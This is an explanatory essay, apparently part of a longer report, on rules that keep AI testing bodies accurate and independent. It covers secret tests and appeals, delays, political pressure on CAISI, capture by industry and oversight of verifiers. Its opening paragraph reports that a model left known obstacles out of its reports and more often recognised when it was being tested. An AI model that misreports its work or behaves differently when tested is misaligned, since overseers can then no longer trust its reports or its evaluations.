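OpenAI's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, a fault similar to GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as the models improve.

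## Rules that limit the testing body's power

A body that can delay or stop a release may do so wrongly, because its test is faulty or because an official wants to punish the company. Rules about who tests, who decides and who sees the evidence can reduce these risks. Most of these rules take time or money, and some let a developer delay a justified restriction.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for such organisations based on four principles. A verifier's findings are evidence, and regulators, courts or insurers decide what to do about them. The bodies that apply the rules neither write them nor police themselves. Companies pay for the tests but do not control them. The scheme needs several organisations that don't exist yet, including one to license verifiers and another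 to handle the money. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a professional interest in the field's growth, although their rules would restrict evaluators as well as companies.

### Error

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA Director both sets the threshold for hacking ability and decides which models pass it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the role needed to catch mistakes. For example, if the classified benchmark contained broken tasks, the people who approved it would have to discover the problem themselves.

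The Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for government use. The extra step would take time and money, but these centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and government contracts. They don't depend on developers for funding, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they could more easily correct an honest mistake by the NSA than contradict it on something it cared about.

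CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, also has several jobs. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's main contact in government for testing, and it helps companies develop voluntary standards. A tester that helped write a standard may be slow to notice that the standard is wrong. But CAISI gets only $10 million a year, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, and splitting it could leave both offices with too few experts.

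Testers can avoid some errors by writing down their plans before they start. If a tester runs 20 independent tests on a safe model, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20). A tester who reported only the alarming result would mislead readers. Kalkar and colleagues propose that verifiers record their questions and methods in advance, and report the planned tests separately from any later exploration. Verifiers could still follow a surprising lead, but readers would know to treat the result with more caution.

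The developer should also see a draft. Brundage and colleagues recommend a structured process that lets companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The developer's engineers might spot a fault such as the misconfigured router in AISI's recent hacking test. This step takes a few days and lets the company press for softer wording, which the tester can discourage by recording every change the company requests.

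### Secret tests and the right to contest them

A developer whose model fails a secret test will want to see the questions. Suppose the rules allow a model to complete at most 20 of 200 hacking tasks, and the tester reports that it completed 24. If the grader wrongly counted five of those as successes, the model should have passed. But if the tester hands over the tasks, the developer can train its next model on them, and the tester can no longer rely on the test.

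The conflict is much milder when the tester has found a specific danger, because the tester can run a working attack in front of the developer's engineers without showing them the other 199 tasks. When the decision depends on a score, there are four main ways to let the developer contest it.

| Solution | What someone can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the method but not the questions | Token budget, number of attempts, pass mark | Doesn't reveal a broken task or a faulty grader |
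| Disclose retired questions | Individual tasks and how the tester graded them | Uses up questions and shows only a sample |
| Let a cleared reviewer see everything | The whole test, on the developer's behalf | The reviewer can't freely consult the developer |
| Have a second body repeat the test | Whether the result holds up | Takes time and gives dangerous models another chance to pass |

Publishing the method is the least burdensome limit, and the tester should do it in any case. But the published method may not match what the tester did. OpenAI's version of the ExploitGym grader, for example, lacked a check that the published paper described. If the tester published a hash of the questions, the grading software and the pass mark before the test, an outside reviewer could confirm that the tester had not altered any of them after seeing the result.

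Disclosing retired questions lets the developer check the grading. If the grader gets 10% of its answers wrong and the tester discloses 50 questions chosen at random, the chance that the sample contains no mistakes is about 0.5% (0.9^50). For a grader that gets 2% wrong, the chance is about 36%, so disclosure detects high error rates more reliably than low ones. The tester shouldn't choose which questions to disclose, because it could pick those it was sure were graded correctly. It also has to replace the questions it discloses, and some are too dangerous to publish even after they are retired.

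A cleared reviewer can examine the whole test without showing it to the developer. British courts use a similar arrangement in some national security cases, where a special advocate sees secret evidence on behalf of a person who may not see it. After that, the two can communicate about the evidence only under tight restrictions. Similar restrictions would hamper a reviewer of an AI test, because the developer's engineers are often the people who could explain a strange result. The reviewer could send the engineers written questions after the tester had checked that the questions revealed nothing secret, but this would slow the appeal.

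Retesting a model is a way to check a disputed finding without showing anyone the original test. Kalkar and colleagues would send disputed findings to a panel of one or more verifiers that had no part in the original evaluation. The organisation that manages the funding would choose the panel and pay it from a protected reserve, so that neither the company nor the first tester could block a retest by withholding money. Any unresolved dispute would be noted in the record of the assessment. Kalkar and colleagues adapted the idea from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can order an independent expert review of a financial firm at the firm's expense.

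A second test can also let dangerous models through. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a test flagged 45 of the 50 dangerous models and 95 of the 950 safe ones. If every flagged model got an equally accurate, independent retest and a pass cleared it for sale, the number of safe models blocked would fall from 95 to about 10, but four or five more dangerous models would reach the market. At the earlier invented costs of $2 billion for blocking a safe model and $10 billion for releasing a dangerous one, the retests would avoid about $171 billion in losses and add $45 billion in harm. They would not be worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model cost more than about $38 billion.

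For a fair comparison, the second body has to test the same weights, which it can confirm with the model's fingerprint. A model that the developer has changed to fix the problem needs a new test rather than an appeal. The second body should also write its own questions, because any broken tasks in the first test would produce the same wrong result again.

A testing programme can use all four methods without applying each one to every dispute. It can publish its procedure for every test, disclose a sample of questions when a developer challenges the grading, and save the retest for a result that would keep a model off the market. The NSA's classified benchmark leaves fewer options because even its retired tasks might reveal real attack methods. The benchmark would need reviewers and a second tester with security clearances, and the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists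 proposes could do either job.

Some disputes will still reach a court. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a developer could ask for an expedited hearing at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify an emergency order. The developer could then go to the federal district court in Washington, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. Judges are unlikely to regrade a hacking test, but they can more easily decide whether officials followed their own procedure and had evidence for their conclusion. This is another reason to require a written plan and a full record.

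### Delay

Deadlines can stop a tester from taking too long, but appeals also take time. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between models at the leading laboratories. If a tester and a developer spent 10 days arguing over access, 20 on the test, 10 on the developer's response and 20 on a retest, the developer might have a newer model ready by the end of those 60 days.

Kalkar and colleagues would shorten disputes over access by letting an arbitration authority make the final decision. A company that objected to a request would have to propose an alternative, such as different data that could be used to answer the same question. EU law uses a similar procedure when large online platforms object to researchers' requests for data. A verifier could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not get a favourable report by stalling.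 An arbitrator who decides quickly will sometimes misjudge a difficult request, giving testers less access than they need or more than the company should have to provide.

### Favouritism

When officials decide without published criteria, they can favour one company over another and nobody can prove it. Under Executive Order 14409, the "trusted partners" that get early access to a powerful model can repair their systems before attackers have the model, and may gain an advantage over competitors. The order doesn't say what qualifies a company as a partner. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. If the government then rejected an electricity company but accepted a similar one, the rejected company could cite the criteria.

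Requiring written reasons also limits the testing body's power over models. The FRONTIER Act would require them for its emergency orders. The Secretary would have to withdraw an order once the developer met its conditions or the danger passed. Congress would get a copy of each order and a report twice a year on how the Secretary had used the power. If two models had similar results and only one was restricted, the restricted model's developer, Congress and the courts could ask why. The directive against Anthropic in June gave the company no such explanation.

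Developers may design their models to meet published criteria without making them safer, and criminals can learn what a model is good at if an agency publishes detailed reasons for its decisions. The agency can limit both problems by publishing the criteria and a short explanation of its decisions, and giving the technical details only to the developer, the court and the relevant committees in Congress.

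### Political pressure and the Burns case

Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, became CAISI's director in April 2026. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his work at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. One source also said some senior White House figures had not been briefed about his selection.

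The Commerce Department gave Mitchell (2026) a milder account, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org*. The department thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said it had decided to move in a different direction. By this account, it chose Chris Fall, a scientist who had served in the first Trump administration, while Burns was still being onboarded. The two accounts differ on who made the decision, but neither mentions a formal finding that Burns had a conflict of interest.

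Burns's independence from industry was a legitimate concern, because he would have overseen tests of models from his former employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and might have wanted to work for one of them again. According to Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock to take the job, which removed the most obvious financial conflict. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. A strict cooling-off rule would have kept Burns away from decisions about both companies, which would have been a large part of his job.

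A government could reasonably bar people with Burns's history from leading its testing body, but it should make that rule before it appoints anyone and apply it to people from every company. The reported reason for removing Burns was his connection to one company that the administration was fighting. His removal gives later directors a reason to worry about their jobs if they find that a model from a company the White House dislikes is safe, or that a model from a company it likes is dangerous, though it doesn't prove that the White House wanted to change any test result.

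Fall resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not say why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. He was the third testing chief it had lost in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump’s China AI fight reignites*. CAISI still had no permanent director in November, when two former officials told AP that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. AISI has benefited from close links to the rest of the British government, and some people think reporting to the White House could bring CAISI more attention and money. A testing body can brief a president's staff, though, without letting them decide what it finds or whether anyone else hears about it. Even before the White House stopped CAISI's public assessments in June, it had told CAISI to take down an announcement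 about working with Microsoft, Google and xAI while officials finished the executive order, according to Hindustan Times.

Congress could give the director a fixed term and require written reasons for a dismissal. The Oversight Board that Meta set up to hear appeals about content on its platforms has stronger protection, because a separate group of trustees, who also serve fixed terms, must consent before a board member's contract ends. With a similar rule at CAISI, the White House would have had to convince somebody else that Burns should go. The president's constitutional power to remove officials may limit such protections inside the government. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body that licenses verifiers could sit outside the government, which would also avoid government salary caps. But voters would have less control over that body, and an incompetent director would be harder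 to remove.

Rules against interference also depend on staff being willing to report it. In 2022, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on political interference at the federal health agencies. Staff told the GAO they had seen what they considered interference, but the agencies logged no formal reports of it from 2010 through 2021. According to Axios' *Political interference underreported at federal health agencies, watchdog says*, some staff feared retaliation and others didn't know how to report it. A testing body could depend less on staff coming forward by publishing a summary of every test on a fixed date unless a named official ordered it in writing not to, and by sending each such order to Congress.

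### Capture by industry

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and the ratings stopped reflecting the risk. Kalkar and colleagues fear the same will happen if developers choose and pay their own verifiers, as the six companies in the September accord will do with their auditors.

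If each of five auditors independently has a 30% chance of giving a badly run company a clean report, a company that can try all five has an 83% chance of getting at least one clean report (1 − 0.7^5). If somebody else assigns one auditor at random, the company's chance is 30%. This can happen even if every auditor is honest, as long as the company can withhold the unfavourable reports.

The FRONTIER Act would deal with part of the problem. The bill text from the Office of Rep. Trahan would bar a large developer from hiring a firm for its annual compliance audit if either has a financial interest in the other, and from tying the fee to the results. The audit report would have to disclose any conflicts of interest among the auditor's staff. But the developer would still choose the auditor, as it would choose its IVO.

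Kalkar and colleagues would take that choice away. Companies would have to pay into a common fund, and an independent administrator would assign the verifiers and pay them as they completed each stage. Verifiers would get no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. A company could object to a verifier that had a documented conflict or lacked the right expertise, but could not pick a replacement. The scheme borrows from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies and collects its fees by law. Without a law, such a fund would depend on the companies' goodwill. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, but the board still relies on Meta to add more.

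The benefit of having several verifiers depends on who chooses among them. Fathom, which advocates IVOs, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing organisations that can improve their methods and can lose their licences for poor work. Verifiers have a reason to compete on quality if an administrator assigns work on that basis, but if developers assign it, they may choose the most lenient verifier, as banks did with the rating agencies.

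Individual testers also need rules. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude anyone who owns shares in the company under test, or whose immediate family does. They would also bar a verifier from selling advice to companies it evaluates, because it might go easy on a good customer or on work it had recommended. Government staff can have conflicts too. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that a senior adviser to President Biden and staff he had hired had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and that the staff pushed for policies Anthropic supported. Some people called this a conflict of interest. The case concerned policy rather than testing, and a financial tie does not prove that anyone's advice changed, but outsiders can consider whether it did only if they know about the tie.

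These rules shrink an already small pool of experts, many of whom have worked for the developers or know people who do. These experts may also share the developers' views about which dangers matter, and banning them from owning shares would not change that. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to detect political or ideological conflicts of interest. Using testers with different backgrounds would help because they are less likely to overlook the same things.

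### Leaks and misuse of access

Confidentiality rules protect a developer's secrets, but they can also give the developer an excuse to obstruct a test. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could make auditors work on its premises and restrict their note-taking and copying. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the licensing body, or a contractor it trusts, check verifiers' security, so that a developer could not reject a strict verifier by calling it insecure. A verifier that mishandled secrets could lose its licence and face legal action.

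Each reader would also get only the findings they need. The company and the licensing body would get the full report, a business that uses the model would get the results relevant to that use, and the public would get a standard statement of what the verifier tested, the result and its limits. This would protect trade secrets, but outsiders would have to trust the people who had read the full report.

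A tester can also misuse a model without leaking anything. Government testers often receive a version with reduced safeguards, which could be useful to the military or to intelligence agencies. A developer that limits military use of its models, as Anthropic does, would not want a test copy used to get around those limits. The law could allow the tester to use the model only for the evaluation, require a log of every use and end access when the work is finished. Kalkar and colleagues also propose that the licensing body decide whether each request for information is proportionate to the question in the verifier's plan, so a request on an unrelated subject would be easy to notice.

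An overly strict limit would waste useful discoveries. If a model under test finds a flaw in hospital software, the tester should be able to warn the software's maker. The rule could let testers report such flaws for repair but forbid them to use the flaws in attacks. This would be hard to enforce inside an agency that secretly does both repair and attack work, which is another reason to have someone outside the NSA run the tests.

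### Who checks the testers

The FRONTIER Act would require the GAO to report to Congress every year on the market for IVOs and their independence from the AI industry. The GAO could recommend changes but not make them. The summary of the bill doesn't mention independence from the government, so the reports might not cover the kind of government pressure CAISI has faced.

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation and would set standards subject to final government approval. Kalkar and colleagues describe a licensing body that would examine some evaluations at random, along with the most consequential ones and any that had drawn credible complaints. It could accept the work, ask for corrections or find it seriously deficient. A verifier whose conclusions lacked support would have to repeat the analysis or do more tests at its own expense,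 and serious or repeated failures would stop it from getting new work.

The licensing body could also test an AI verifier by sending it a model with a deliberately planted flaw. Some forensic laboratories already receive simulated cases mixed in with their ordinary work, so that examiners don't know when someone is checking them. If the verifier missed the flaw, the licensing body would learn more about the quality of its work than it would from reviewing its paperwork. These checks would be expensive, because each would need a new flawed model with a believable history. Kalkar and colleagues say the licensing body should not evaluate developers' models itself, because it would then have to judge its own work.

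### Whether safeguards leave the body powerless

Too many safeguards might leave a testing body unable to stop anything. If a justified restriction has to pass six separate stages, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking it, only about 53% survive (0.9^6). A developer with good lawyers could improve its odds by contesting every stage. This calculation applies only to safeguards that work as vetoes, and many do not.

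| Safeguard | Effect on the power to stop a release | Effect on the credibility of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tester and decision-maker | Reduces the tester's power but not necessarily the government's | Increases it, because the tester has no decision to defend |
| Plan recorded in advance | Almost none | Increases it |
| Published criteria and written reasons | Reduces the power to decide arbitrarily | Increases it |
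| Retest by a second body | Reduces it if one pass clears the model | Increases it if the second test is independent |
| Court review | Reduces it most where the evidence is weak | Increases it if the court examines the evidence |
| Limits on use of the model | Reduces power over unrelated matters only | Little direct effect |
| Common fund and assigned verifiers | Increases it, because developers can't choose a lenient tester | Increases it |
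| Protection from dismissal | Increases the tester's power to resist pressure | Increases it |

The objection is strongest for appeals and court review, especially if a model stays on sale until they end. A law can reduce this problem by letting an urgent restriction take effect first and requiring a quick review afterwards, as the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would. A mistaken order then harms the developer, but only for a limited time.

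Safeguards can also give a testing body more leverage. A tester that cannot block a release depends on people believing its findings, and they have more reason to believe them if the developer didn't choose the tester and the White House can't rewrite the report. Fair procedures, such as published criteria and a right of appeal, should also make voluntary testing more attractive to developers by lowering *k*, the chance in the earlier inequality that a developer suffers a penalty even after submitting to a test.

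A small testing body can't afford all of these safeguards at once. Recording a plan, disclosing financial interests and giving written reasons cost little and hardly slow a test. A second test can cost as much as the first, so a body with CAISI's budget might have to reserve it for cases where the first result would keep a model off the market.
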